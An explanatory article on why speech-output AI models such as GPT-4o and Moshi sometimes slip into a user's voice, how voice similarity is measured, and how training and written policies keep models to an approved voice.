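# How speech-output AI models are kept from imitating voices and reproducing copyrighted audio

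## How speech-output models produce a voice

On 8 August 2024, OpenAI disclosed in a safety report, the *GPT-4o System Card*, that GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, had on rare occasions during testing answered in a voice like that of the person speaking to it. The report includes a recording in which the model calls out "No!" and then continues in a voice resembling the tester's.

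GPT-4o is a speech-output model, which means it generates speech directly. Older voice assistants generate text, which a separate program reads aloud. A reading program built on one speaker's recordings has one voice, but a speech-output model can produce many, depending on its training and the audio it has just received. It may also reproduce parts of the recordings it was trained on. Developers add controls to prevent the model from imitating voices and reproducing copyrighted audio, and how much control is needed depends on which part of the system produces the voice.

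### Three designs

In the oldest design, the cascade, a speech recogniser turns the user's words into text, a language model writes a reply, and a text-to-speech program reads it aloud. The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026). The text-to-speech program determines the voice but receives only text from the conversation, so a cascade cannot start speaking in the user's voice unless somebody deliberately gives that program a recording of the user. However, a cascade typically takes several seconds to respond, and its transcript loses emotion, accent and background sounds, according to *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024).

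A turn-based speech-to-speech model uses a single network to process the user's audio and generate speech. Advanced Voice Mode is the best-known example. The system waits for a silence marking the end of the user's turn, adds the user's audio to the conversation so far, and has the network generate a spoken reply. OpenAI reports an average response time of 320 milliseconds for GPT-4o, similar to a person's in conversation. The voice comes from a recorded sample that OpenAI places in the system message (the developer's instructions to the model) and from training the model to answer in that sample's voice. Because one network handles both input and output, the part that generates speech also receives the sound of the user's voice.

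A full-duplex model doesn't take turns with the user. The example with the fullest public description is Moshi, which the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024. Every 80 milliseconds, its network takes in the newest slice of the user's audio and puts out a slice of its own, which may be speech or near-silence, so it receives the user's audio even while it is speaking. Moshi's voice comes from the last stage of its training, where the model's side of every conversation had one actor's voice while the user's voice changed from example to example.

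Moshi is trained to predict both sides of a conversation, its own and the user's. In live use, the software discards the predictions for the user and feeds in the real audio instead. Défossez and colleagues kept the ability to predict the user's side because it lets them generate simulated dialogues for testing, but it also means that the network that produces Moshi's speech has learned to produce the other speaker's.

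OpenAI moved ChatGPT Voice to a full-duplex design on 8 July 2026 with two models, GPT-Live-1 and the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini. They decide many times a second whether to speak, wait or interrupt, and they offer nine predefined voices. For harder questions, GPT-Live uses another model, at launch GPT-5.5, and keeps talking while that model works. The part that talks still receives the user's audio directly, so this design lacks the cascade's protection. Developers gained access to GPT-Live-1, with support for custom voices, on 10 September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT-Live-1 in the API*. Its successor, GPT-Live-1.1, has run in ChatGPT for Plus and Pro subscribers since 15 October and became available to developers on 20 November, Beijing time, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI向开发者开放GPT-Live-1.1语音模型* (2026).

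OpenAI did not disclose GPT-Live's architecture details or training data, according to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* in the newsletter The Batch. Moshi is an example of how a full-duplex model can produce a voice, but GPT-Live may well do some of it differently.

Some models combine features of these designs. The survey *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025) describes some that write out a text answer and then generate the matching speech, and others that produce text and speech on separate output channels. The risk that such a hybrid will imitate the user's voice depends on whether the part that generates sound has access to the user's audio or only to words.

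### Audio tokens and next-token prediction

A text language model predicts the next token in a sequence, where each token is a word or piece of a word from a fixed list. Raw sound is hard to predict this way because a recording commonly has 24,000 measurements a second, each with 65,536 possible values when stored as a 16-bit number. Developers therefore first compress the sound with a neural codec, a pair of networks. One encodes audio into a short series of codes, which are the audio tokens, and the other turns the codes back into audio.

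Moshi's codec, Mimi, divides sound into 12.5 frames per second and describes each frame with eight codes, each drawn from a list of 2,048 entries. One second of speech therefore takes 100 audio tokens, while the same second of English would take three or four text tokens. The audio is still heavily compressed. Each code takes 11 bits, so a second of speech takes 1,100 bits, compared with 384,000 in the uncompressed recording.

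Codecs of this family capture a lot of detail with few codes by successive correction. The first code gives a rough approximation of the frame, the next encodes the remaining error, and so on. Mimi varies this scheme. Its first code carries mainly the linguistic content, and the other seven encode the acoustic detail by successive correction.

Once sound is a sequence of tokens, a model can learn to continue it as it would continue a text. It assigns a probability to a whole sequence by multiplying the probabilities of the individual steps:

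P(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ) = P(u₁) × P(u₂ | u₁) × … × P(uₙ | u₁, …, uₙ₋₁)

Here u₁ to uₙ are the tokens, and the bar means "given". Training adjusts the network so that real recordings receive high probabilities. To generate speech, the software draws a token from the predicted distribution, appends it to the sequence and repeats. (Moshi uses a large network to move from frame to frame and a small one to fill in the codes within each frame, which saves a great deal of computation, but the principle is the same.)

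The tokens encode words, timbre, room echo and hiss together, so the model predicts them all at once, and the formula has no separate term for the voice. In real recordings, the best guide to how someone will sound in the next tenth of a second is how they sounded just before. A model that learns to continue recordings well therefore also learns to continue any speaker's voice.

Whether a model can reproduce a speaker's voice depends on the kind of token it uses. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) contrasts codec tokens with codes taken from networks built for speech understanding. Those codes preserve what was said but lose the speaker's identity, whereas codec tokens retain it, even for speakers who were not in the codec's training data. This makes codec tokens well suited to both producing natural speech and copying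 voices.

### A voice sample as context

Wang and colleagues at Microsoft built VALL-E on this idea. It is a text-to-speech program and doesn't hold conversations, but it shows most plainly how a sample sets a voice. The user supplies a text and a three-second recording of a speaker. A codec converts the recording into tokens, at 75 frames a second and eight codes per frame, or 1,800 codes in all. The software places these at the start of the sequence, and the model continues from there. A decoder turns the continuation into sound.

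In the paper's notation, the model maximises p(C | x, C̃), where C is the codes for the new speech, x is the text as a string of speech sounds, and C̃ is the codes for the sample. The model takes the words from the text and the voice from the three-second sample placed before the new speech. Changing the voice requires a different sample but no change to the network.

Microsoft's researchers trained VALL-E on 60,000 hours of English speech from more than 7,000 speakers. The network that generates the first code of each frame was trained simply to predict the next token, so any opening stretch of a recording served as the prompt for the rest. It had no separate training in copying voices. A second network, which fills in the other seven codes, receives a sample as a separate input. Wang and colleagues report that, in tests with speakers absent from the training data, listeners rated the output's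 likeness to the real speaker 0.93 points higher than that of the best earlier system. The output also preserved the sample's emotion and room acoustics.

So a model can learn to clone voices through next-token prediction, without a special cloning module, if its tokens preserve the voice and it trains on enough speakers. The method has since become standard in speech synthesis. *VALL-E 2* (2024) also encodes the sample and has the model continue from it.

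The sample in GPT-4o's system message appears to serve the same purpose, although OpenAI has published much less about the mechanics. In a conversation, unlike in VALL-E, the context also contains the user's speech, which is another voice sample for the purposes of next-token prediction. Only further training can teach the model to imitate the developer's sample and not the user's voice.

### Measuring whether two voices match

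Developers need an automatic way to check which voice a model has used, and they usually do this by comparing speaker embeddings. A speaker embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a stretch of speech. The network is trained to produce similar embeddings for recordings of the same speaker and different embeddings for different speakers, whatever words are spoken.

Closeness here usually means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings treated as arrows from a common origin. For embeddings a and b, it is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, (a · b) / (|a| |b|). It is 1 when the arrows point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

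Real embeddings usually have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the selected voice has the embedding (2, 1, 2) and the user's voice (2, −2, 1), both of length 3. The model then produces two segments of speech, with embeddings (4, 4, 7), of length 9, and (6, −3, 2), of length 7. For the first segment and the selected voice the dot product is 8 + 4 + 14 = 26, and 26 / (9 × 3) is 0.96. The other values follow in the same way:

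| Segment | Similarity to the selected voice | Similarity to the user's voice |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 4, 7) | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| (6, −3, 2) | 0.62 | 0.95 |

The first segment is in the selected voice, but the second has switched to the user's voice. A program that required a similarity of at least 0.8 to the selected voice would pass the first segment and stop the second. Setting the threshold takes judgement, because a strict one will also cut off harmless variation, such as a whisper or a laugh.

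Défossez and colleagues used embeddings in this way to test Moshi. They generated 100 hours of conversation between Moshi and a second, synthetic speaker, then checked whether each later Moshi segment was closer to Moshi's opening segment or to the other speaker's. It was closer to Moshi's own voice in 10,249 cases (98.7%) and to the other speaker's in 133 (1.3%). The result is encouraging for such a simple method of fixing the voice, but the test measures only whether Moshi imitated its conversation partner. It cannot show that Moshi kept to its assigned voice, because a segment in some third voice would still be matched to whichever of the two references was closer.

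### Three aims that need separate controls

People discussing voice safety often conflate three aims: that a model speak only in an approved voice, that it not imitate real people, and that it not reproduce protected recordings, melodies or lyrics. A system can fail at one of these and still meet the other two.

A speech-output model can deviate from its approved voice without imitating a real person or copying a protected work. For example, it might drift halfway through an answer into a synthetic voice that resembles nobody in particular. OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-4o was strict, counting even output in another of the company's own preset voices as a deviation from the selected one.

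A list of approved voices protects people from imitation only to the extent that the people whose recordings were used actually consented. If a developer approves a custom voice made from recordings of an actor who never agreed to it, the model's speech in that voice imitates the actor, even though the voice is on the list and even if the sentences are entirely new.

If a user asks for the lyrics of a current hit and the model reads them out in full in its usual preset voice, a program that compares speaker embeddings will not detect the copyrighted lyrics. A filter that looks for lyrics in a transcript will likewise miss a copied voice. OpenAI's report on GPT-4o therefore lists unauthorised voice generation and copyrighted content as separate risks, with separate measures for each.

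A model can fail at several of these aims at once. Défossez and colleagues note that a speech model that repeats a passage from its training data may reproduce the voice's pitch and tone along with the text, and potentially the background melody. A model that replayed part of a well-known song recording would be using a real singer's voice instead of its intended one, and would probably be infringing copyright.

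A convincing copy of someone's voice helps criminals impersonate that person to relatives or a bank, and OpenAI warns that it could also be used to spread false information. Even if nobody is deceived, the person loses control over what their voice is used to say and who profits from it. Reproducing copyrighted audio infringes the rights of songwriters, performers and record companies, because their work reaches listeners without permission or payment.

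## How a model slips into the user's voice

### The "No!" recording

In a short recording that OpenAI published with its report on GPT-4o, the model exclaims "No!" and then, according to the caption, begins "continuing the sentence in a similar sounding voice to the red teamer's voice". A red teamer is a tester who looks for harmful or unintended behaviour. Laptop Mag's *I was excited for this new ChatGPT feature* describes the model suddenly switching mid-answer from a male voice to a copy of the user's. OpenAI considers this unintentional and distinguishes it from deliberate misuse, such as a fraudster uploading a clip of somebody and asking for a speech in that person's voice.

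OpenAI reported "rare instances" during testing but gave no rate, count or cause. It also acknowledged that the model still had this weakness and that the company relied on a separate classifier to end the conversation when the voice changed.

The closest thing to an explanation is in a footnote in the report. OpenAI correlated some of the instances with short, often inaudible messages from the user. These tend to arise when there is loud background noise, such as when someone uses the model hands-free while driving, or when the user coughs. According to the footnote, live voice conversations also need more turns than text conversations, and those turns are more often truncated or malformed. OpenAI did not publish how often such messages occur without imitation, so the correlation does not establish that noise was the cause.

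TechRadar's *It's not an echo* stated outright that a noisy input had triggered the imitation. heise's *ChatGPT imitated the user's voice during internal OpenAI tests* was more careful, noting that OpenAI gives no reason for the case in the recording and attributing the noise theory to Ars Technica. heise also likened the effect to prompt injection, in which material slipped into a model's input overrides the developer's instructions, but the comparison is loose because a noise such as a cough contains no instruction.

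Any account of what happened inside GPT-4o is therefore an inference. The one below is based on how such models generally work and on tests of other models.

### Why a continuation keeps the speaker

Google's AudioLM (Borsos, Marinier and colleagues, 2022) showed before VALL-E that a model trained to continue recordings keeps the speaker's voice. Given a few seconds of speech from a person who was not in its training data, AudioLM continued speaking in that person's voice. It had no transcript and no text to read, so it had to choose the words as well as the sound. In that respect it is more like a conversational model than VALL-E is, since VALL-E reads a given text in the voice of a three-second sample.

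Three seconds of audio is enough for a recognisable copy of a voice, but more audio makes a better one. *RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open-source voice cloning models with samples of different lengths. Similarity to the target speaker rose steeply as the sample grew from a few seconds to roughly 8 to 12 seconds, then levelled off. Stronger models such as CosyVoice and Higgs kept improving with longer samples, while StyleTTS2 and OZSpeech gained little from them. Someone who talks to a voice assistant for a minute supplies five times the 12 seconds needed for most of the benefit.

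These programs are built to copy voices, and their users ask them to. Their results show how little audio a good copy needs, but not how often a conversational model will copy a voice unprompted.

Using the same benchmark, Jin and colleagues found that background noise or a second speaker in the sample substantially reduces the quality of cloning. So if noise contributed to GPT-4o's imitations, it probably didn't do so by making the user's voice easier to copy. An inaudible message also contains almost none of the user's voice, so the model would have had to take the timbre from earlier in the conversation. More plausibly, noise produced malformed turns, which left the model with poor information about who was supposed to be speaking.

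### Continuing the user, or answering in the user's voice

When a turn-based model such as GPT-4o begins its first reply, its context contains the developer's system message, which includes a sample of the preset voice, followed by the user's question. If the sample lasts 10 seconds and the question 20, then at Moshi's rate of 100 audio tokens a second, the context would hold 1,000 tokens in the preset voice followed by 2,000 in the user's.

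Conversational models normally have markers in the context that show where one participant stops and the other starts, and post-training teaches the model to use the preset voice after the assistant's marker. Without the markers and this training, the user's voice would be the better guess for how the audio continues, since there is more of it and it came last. When a model imitates the user, the learned association between the assistant's marker and the preset voice has failed, which can happen in two places.

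One possible cause is that the model fails to separate its turn from the user's and generates what the user might say next, in the user's voice. Text models have the same fault when they finish an answer and then write the user's next question instead of stopping. In text this looks like a formatting error, but in audio the user hears their own voice saying something they never said.

The model may instead answer as the assistant but with the user's timbre. In this case, its words fit the assistant's role and only the voice is wrong.

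The words can help to tell these two errors apart. Suppose a user asks when to plant tomatoes, and the model replies that it depends on the last frost and asks whether the user has a greenhouse. If the model then answers its own question in the user's voice, saying that there is only a balcony, it has continued the user's turn. If it gave the advice about the frost in the user's voice, it has answered in the wrong timbre.

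Basic probability shows why the distinction matters for prevention. The chance of hearing the user's voice is the sum of the two routes:

P(user's voice) = P(user's turn) × P(user's voice | user's turn) + P(assistant's turn) × P(user's voice | assistant's turn)

"User's turn" means that the model is generating the user's side of the conversation, and "assistant's turn" means that it is generating its own. The equation holds for the model's output even though the network has no separate mechanisms for the two. To use invented numbers, suppose the model wrongly generates the user's turn in 1 reply out of 1,000 and always uses the user's voice when it does. Suppose also that it uses the user's voice in 1 out of 2,000 of its own turns. The total probability of a reply in the user's voice is then 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0005, or about 0.0015, which is about one reply in 670.

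Suppose a cough produces a malformed turn, which raises the chance of the model taking the user's turn to 5% for the next reply. The total becomes about 0.05, or one reply in 20, even though the model is no worse at choosing a voice for its own turns. Training only on correct replies in the preset voice would reduce the second term but might leave the first almost unchanged. Reducing the first term requires teaching the model to recognise where turns begin and end, even in poor audio.

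Once a slip begins, it may also sustain itself. Each new token joins the context, so after half a second in the user's voice, the most recent audio is in that voice and the model becomes more likely to continue in it. This would explain why GPT-4o kept speaking in the tester's voice after the first syllables, though OpenAI has not confirmed it.

The recording fits either error. The model may have begun to supply the tester's side of the conversation, which could well start with an objection such as "No!", or it may have carried on with its own answer in the wrong voice. The caption's phrase "continuing the sentence" could describe either. OpenAI has not said which error occurred.

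How well a model ties voices to roles depends partly on its training data, which is easy to mislabel. *MOSS-TTSD* (2026), which turns written dialogue into speech with several speakers, at first labeled its training recordings by combining the output of two programs, one that divided the audio roughly by speaker and one that assigned a speaker to each piece of the transcript. The labels were wrong where the two disagreed. The developers later replaced both with a single program that produces the transcript and speaker labels together, which reduced these errors. Another version switched between voices better after fine-tuning on a cleaner subset of the data.

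A model trained on dialogue with wrong speaker labels learns that one participant can speak in the other's voice. Any developer who trains on recorded conversations has to solve this labelling problem. MOSS-TTSD isn't a voice assistant, however, and its difficulties with labelling aren't evidence about GPT-4o's training data, which OpenAI has described only in general terms.

### Separate streams in full-duplex models

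A full-duplex model handles the user's speech and its own as parallel streams instead of one sequence of turns. *RetroThinker* (2026), a paper on spoken reasoning, describes how Moshi does this. At every step, the large network takes in three streams: the user's audio, Moshi's own audio, and a transcript of Moshi's words timed to its speech. It predicts the next piece of Moshi's text, and the small network then generates the matching audio tokens.

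The position of a token thus shows whose speech it is, and there is no end-of-turn marker for the model to miss. When Moshi predicts what the user will say, the prediction goes in the user's stream, and in live use the software discards it. This removes the easiest way for a model to continue the user's turn aloud. It doesn't prevent the model from answering in the user's timbre, because the network that generates the speech continuously receives the user's audio.

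Défossez and colleagues checked whether Moshi slipped into the other speaker's voice during 100 hours of test conversation with a synthetic partner. They found that 133 of Moshi's later segments (1.3%) were closer to the partner's voice than to its own. They compared the voices using speaker embeddings from WavLM, a widely used speech network. Each speaker's first segment served as the reference, and they excluded all segments that began in the first 15 seconds so that Moshi's opening words would not be compared with themselves. When they grouped the segments by start time, they found no decline in how consistently Moshi kept its own voice as the conversations went on. They credit this consistency to the simple choice of using one voice for Moshi during instruction tuning, the stage of post-training that teaches a model to hold a conversation.

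The 133 deviating segments amount to about one per 45 minutes of conversation. That would be a lot for a product with millions of users, but not every such segment is necessarily a copy. An embedding computed from a laugh or a very short "yes" is unreliable, and a segment can count as "closer to the other speaker" by a narrow margin when it matches neither voice well. However, the test conditions were also easier than real use, because the synthetic partner's audio had no coughs or noise from an open car window, the kinds of sounds OpenAI associated with imitation. The result is therefore good evidence that consistent training works in clean conversations, but only weak evidence about noisy ones.

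NVIDIA's PersonaPlex, a 2026 full-duplex model that builds on Moshi, lets the developer choose its voice with a recorded sample, which goes into the model's own audio stream before the conversation starts. This applies VALL-E's method to a full-duplex setting. Because the sample and the user's speech arrive in separate streams rather than a single sequence, the model can learn to take its voice only from its own stream. Moshi has a lower risk of copying the user's voice because its instruction tuning used one fixed voice for its side of every conversation. PersonaPlex has to be able to adopt many voices, so it depends more on attending to the right stream.

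Less is public about how GPT-Live, OpenAI's current voice system, keeps to its own voice. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) explains that GPT-Live no longer uses a turn detector, the small model that used to decide when the user had finished speaking. Audio now flows into and out of the voice model continuously. A server still divides the conversation into messages for the transcript and parts of the safety system, and it may revise who was speaking as more audio arrives, but the voice model doesn't wait for these decisions. The malformed turns that OpenAI mentioned in 2024 should therefore affect GPT-Live less, although OpenAI hasn't published a test of this.

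In the new design, when a long call approaches the limit of the model's context, the system prepares a second copy of the model with a shortened version of the conversation and switches to it without a pause. If GPT-Live takes its voice from a sample in the context, as GPT-4o did, the shortened version has to keep that sample. Uberti and Malkani do not explain how the system sets the voice, so testing is needed to find out whether the switch can affect it.

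OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports that early testing found the model's behavior on voice cloning and impersonation "policy-compliant by default", with no system-level safeguards in place. This is encouraging, but the card gives no figure for how often the output voice changes. It also doesn't make clear whether testers asked the model to imitate people or checked whether it did so unasked.

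### The user's identity inside the model

A model can imitate the user only if information about the user's voice reaches the part that generates speech. *Privacy-Preserving End-to-End Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models* (Kuzmin, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this happens in two full-duplex models, Moshi and SALM-Duplex, the second of which the researchers rebuilt for the study. The paper is about privacy, but its measurements are just as relevant to imitation.

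They fed recordings of many speakers into each model and saved its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They then trained a separate speaker-recognition network to decide from these numbers alone whether two recordings came from the same person. They measured its performance by the equal error rate, which is the error rate when the network's strictness is set so that it wrongly accepts different speakers as often as it wrongly rejects the same speaker. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect system gives 0%.

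| Model and form of the user's audio | Early layer | Middle layer | Last layer | Average of all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi, audio tokens | 7.3% | 5.6% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| SALM-Duplex, audio tokens | 7.5% | 14.0% | 20.1% | 11.2% |
| SALM-Duplex, speech-recognition encoder | 24.6% | 28.6% | 32.1% | 28.5% |

The user's identity was easy to recover at every layer of Moshi. In SALM-Duplex, it became harder to recover towards the last layer, and the signal was much weaker from the start when the audio passed through an encoder first trained for speech recognition. Such an encoder preserves the words rather than the speaker's identity, whereas audio tokens retain the voice, as the previous section explained.

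Moshi may retain the speaker's identity through to its top layers because its training includes predicting the user's audio, which is hard to do well without tracking how the user sounds. This explanation is an inference, but a likely one. If it is right, the information has a legitimate use in the model.

The study by Kuzmin and colleagues cannot prove that imitation occurs, because they did not examine the output voice. They trained a recognition network to identify the user from the model's hidden states, but the part of the model that generates speech may not use the same information. For example, the network identified users from Moshi's hidden states with an error rate of 6.4%, yet in the test by Défossez and colleagues, Moshi's output stayed closer to its own voice than to the user's in 98.7% of segments. The study establishes that the model contains information it could use to copy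 the user's voice. To show that the model uses it, researchers would have to alter the speaker information in the hidden states during a conversation and measure whether the output voice changes.

The recordings were of people reading aloud, from the standard LibriSpeech collection, so the exact percentages may differ in real conversation. Kuzmin and colleagues consider their figures a lower limit on what the models reveal, because a more sophisticated recognition network could probably identify speakers with fewer errors.

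They also tried a program that altered the user's voice in real time before it reached the model. For Moshi, this raised the equal error rate from 6.4% to 36.9%. A model that never receives the user's real voice could presumably copy only the altered one, which would make any imitation useless for fraud and far less disturbing. But Moshi's first response came after 0.72 seconds instead of 0.50, it handled turn-taking correctly in 72% of cases instead of 85%, and the similarity of its text answers to the reference answers fell from 0.50 to 0.39. A developer would also lose some of the benefit of direct audio if the program removed cues such as the user's tone.

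### Drift without a target, and fading style

A model's voice can also drift without becoming more like any particular person's. Speaker embeddings can distinguish drift from imitation if the test compares the output with both the selected voice and the user's. If the voice has only drifted, its similarity to the selected voice falls while its similarity to the user's stays low. A test that compares the output only with the selected voice can't distinguish drift from imitation.

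Developers using Google's Gemini audio models have reported that the voice sometimes stops matching the selected one without coming to resemble the user's. These reports don't measure how often this happens, and a listener may mistake a change of pitch, mood or sound quality for a change of speaker.

Controlled tests show that long outputs alone can degrade a voice. When Jin and colleagues gave their cloning models long texts to read, the spectrum of the speech moved further from the real speaker's, and the models got more words wrong. All the models declined, though CosyVoice and MGM-Omni declined less than most. The models had no conversation partner to imitate, so the decline probably came from small errors that accumulated as each stretch of speech built on the one before.

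Loss of speaking style is another separate problem, because a speaker can sound sad, hurried or loud and still be recognisably the same person. *Style Amnesia* (Lin, Chiang and Lee, 2026) tested how long GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini Live and two open models, Qwen2.5-Omni and Step-Audio 2 mini, keep to a style they have been told to use. Each conversation began with an instruction to use one of ten styles throughout, such as an angry tone, an Indian accent or fast speech. A simulated user then talked with the model until it had given four answers. Each model had 1,000 conversations, covering 100 topics for each style, and automatic judges decided whether each answer was in the requested style.

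Lin and colleagues measured the loss by comparing the share of answers in the right style in each later round with the share in the first round. They averaged the drops, counting any improvement as zero. If the share was 90% in the first round and 60%, 50% and 40% in the next three, the loss would be (30 + 40 + 50) / 3, or 40 percentage points.

GPT-4o and Gemini Live lost between 13.7 and 26.7 points on anger and sadness. GPT-4o mini lost 34.7 on anger, 65.3 on sadness and almost 50 on the Indian accent. Qwen2.5-Omni lost only 3.7 points on anger, but it had rarely sounded angry in the first place. A cascade that Lin and colleagues built for comparison never lost more than 3 points on the emotions, but its text-to-speech program received the style instruction in every turn, while the other models had to carry it over from the beginning. The tested versions date from 2024 and 2025, so the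 figures do not describe GPT-Live.

The models mostly fell back on their default manner, a happy or neutral tone and a North American accent. This is the opposite of voice imitation, in which a model leaves its default voice for someone else's. When asked in a later turn, the models could still repeat the style instruction they had stopped following, and repeating it brought some of the style back.

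Lin and colleagues measured how much weight Step-Audio 2 mini, whose internal workings are open to inspection, gave to the words of the instruction as it generated each answer. For the instruction to speak slowly, the weight fell from 8.55% in the first answer to 0.59% in the fourth, as the growing conversation took up more of the model's attention. The models also followed style instructions in the system message less well than those from the user.

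GPT-4o's voice sample is also in the system message, so its influence might fade in the same way, but nobody has published a test of this. There are two reasons to expect the voice to be more stable than the style. The model's earlier answers keep adding examples of the preset voice, and post-training has rewarded that voice in every spoken reply, whereas a request to sound sad is new in each conversation.

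## The approved-voice rule and how it is trained into the model

### The target

When someone starts a conversation in ChatGPT, their selected voice becomes what OpenAI calls the system voice. According to a footnote in OpenAI's safety report, GPT-4o "should only produce audio in that voice." Switching to another preset voice therefore also breaks the rule, even though the actors behind both voices agreed to the use of their recordings.

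The rule restricts whose voice the model seems to speak in. The model can still whisper, speed up or sound amused, and the rule doesn't limit which words it says.

### Training on a voice sample

OpenAI's account of the training is short. In all of the post-training audio data, the "ideal completions" use the voice sample in the system message as their base voice. An ideal completion is the answer that the developer wants the model to learn to give. A training example of this kind works as follows:

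1. The developer puts a short recording of a preset voice in the system message.
2. A user's spoken question follows, usually in a different voice.
3. The developer supplies the ideal answer, spoken in the preset voice, and the codec converts it into audio tokens.
4. The training software adjusts the network so that the tokens of this answer become more likely.

The developer repeats this with many questions, many users' voices and each of the preset voices.

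OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether actors read out the ideal answers or a speech synthesiser generated them. A synthesiser could have generated any number of answers in an actor's voice from a short recording. Willison (2024), in *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*, quotes OpenAI's statement that its text-to-speech service uses 15-second samples from professional actors for each of its six preset voices.

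Nor has OpenAI published the formula it used, but the standard loss for supervised training of this kind is

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | s, x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here s is the voice sample, x is the user's audio and any earlier conversation, y₁, y₂ and so on are the audio tokens of the ideal answer, and θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the network. Training adjusts θ to make L as small as possible. The sum normally covers only the assistant's tokens, so the model is not trained to predict the user's speech.

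Suppose that at one step the model gives a 60% probability to a token that would continue in the user's timbre and 30% to the correct token, which has the actor's timbre. That step adds 1.2 to the loss (using natural logarithms). If training raises the correct token's probability to 90%, the step adds only 0.1. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, the model can only make the actor's tokens more likely by making others less likely, including those that sound like the user, even though the formula has no separate penalty for the user's voice.

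This works only if the user's voice differs from the preset voice in most of the examples. If a developer generated both sides of every conversation with the same synthetic voice, the model could achieve a low loss by copying either the sample or the user. Varying the user's voice across examples, while always matching the answer to the sample, leaves copying the sample as the only way to achieve a low loss.

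OpenAI trained GPT-4o with a diverse set of input voices, with the stated aim of making the model perform equally well for everyone. It tested this with three of its own preset voices and 27 English voice samples from speakers in many countries, keeping the model's output voice fixed. Answers to the diverse speakers were slightly but not significantly worse than answers to the preset voices, and the model's refusals didn't vary with the speaker. These tests scored the text of the answers, so they can't show whether the output voice was equally stable for all speakers.

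Unlike Moshi, which learned one actor's voice, GPT-4o learned to use whichever voice is in the sample. A network trained that way would probably also copy an unapproved voice if given a sample of it. If so, training alone would not enforce the approved list, and OpenAI would also have to control which recording goes into the system message.

### What the loss leaves open

The loss measures how well the model predicts one particular recording of the answer. If the actor paused before a word and the model predicted no pause, the loss goes up, just as it does when the model predicted another person's voice. The loss doesn't weight the two errors by how much harm they could do. A developer could target the voice directly by adding a separate penalty based on the similarity of speaker embeddings, but OpenAI hasn't described one.

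This kind of training also does little to teach the model to return to the preset voice after drifting from it. At every step in training, the earlier tokens of the answer come from the ideal recording, so they are all in the preset voice. In live use, the model continues from its own output, and if that output starts to sound like the user, the model is in a situation that its training examples never contained. A developer could address this by adding examples in which the assistant has already drifted and the ideal answer returns to the preset voice.

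A third gap is coverage. OpenAI's testers used early versions of GPT-4o from March to June 2024, and the company turned some of what they found into new synthetic training data. This can fill gaps once someone has found them, but a request for a song, a cough in the middle of a turn or a user who does impressions may still fall outside the model's training.

The recordings also implicitly determine how much the preset voice may vary. If the ideal answers include the actor whispering, laughing and speaking with a French accent, the model learns that all of these belong to the same voice. If the actor always reads in a level tone, the same loss pushes the model towards a level tone in every answer. A developer therefore needs to decide which variations are acceptable before making the recordings. OpenAI has published some of its decisions about this.

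### OpenAI's written rules, and Google's

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. The 27 October 2025 edition includes a rule titled "Always use the preset voice", which limits any model that can generate speech to the voice selected by the user or developer (OpenAI, 2025). The model may still change its tone, pace or vocabulary, as long as a human could modulate their voice in the same way.

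Every rule in the document has a level of authority. The preset-voice rule is at "system" level, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that neither users nor developers can override rules at that level. A separate rule on accents has only "user" authority, so it is a default that an explicit request for another accent can override.

OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list no change to the voice rules in the 18 August revision. The 29 October revision reorganised the document around five values and removed most of the detailed style guidance, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). The accent rule may have been removed, since it was in a section of style guidelines for audio and video. The preset-voice rule was in a different part of the document and is more likely to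 have survived. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged.

The document also describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, which can differ from how they actually behave. OpenAI usually writes it to be up to three months ahead of its current models, and acknowledges that training may lag behind the text or teach something the text prohibits. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that when OpenAI published the October 2026 revision, it again said its models did not yet fully reflect the document.

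The OpenAI usage policies that took effect in October 2025 prohibit using someone's likeness, including their voice, without their consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. In its guide to custom voices, OpenAI also tells developers not to impersonate others. OpenAI's July 2026 announcement of GPT-Live goes further than the Model Spec's wording. It describes the system as designed for conversation and "not voice impersonation", with safeguards to stop it from imitating a real person's voice.

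The December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy prohibits impersonating a living or dead person without explicit disclosure if the intent is to deceive. It might therefore allow a clearly labelled parody that copied a voice perfectly, while OpenAI's preset-voice rule would prevent the model from producing that voice. Google's policy also covers impersonation through words alone, which the preset-voice rule does not address.

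Policies on what users may do cannot cover unintended voice imitation. In the "No!" recording, the tester hadn't asked for a copy of their voice and wasn't deceiving anyone, so the imitation counts as a failure only under a rule about the model's own output.

### Hard cases

**Accents.** A rule about speaker identity permits accents, because a person who puts on an accent is still the same person. In its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI counts it as an error to refuse to explain cloud computing in a Mexican accent, to exaggerate the accent, or to bring tortillas into the answer. OpenAI also promotes the ability to do accents. VentureBeat's *In crowded voice AI market, OpenAI bets on instruction following* reports that OpenAI's gpt-realtime model can follow an instruction to speak emphatically in a French accent.

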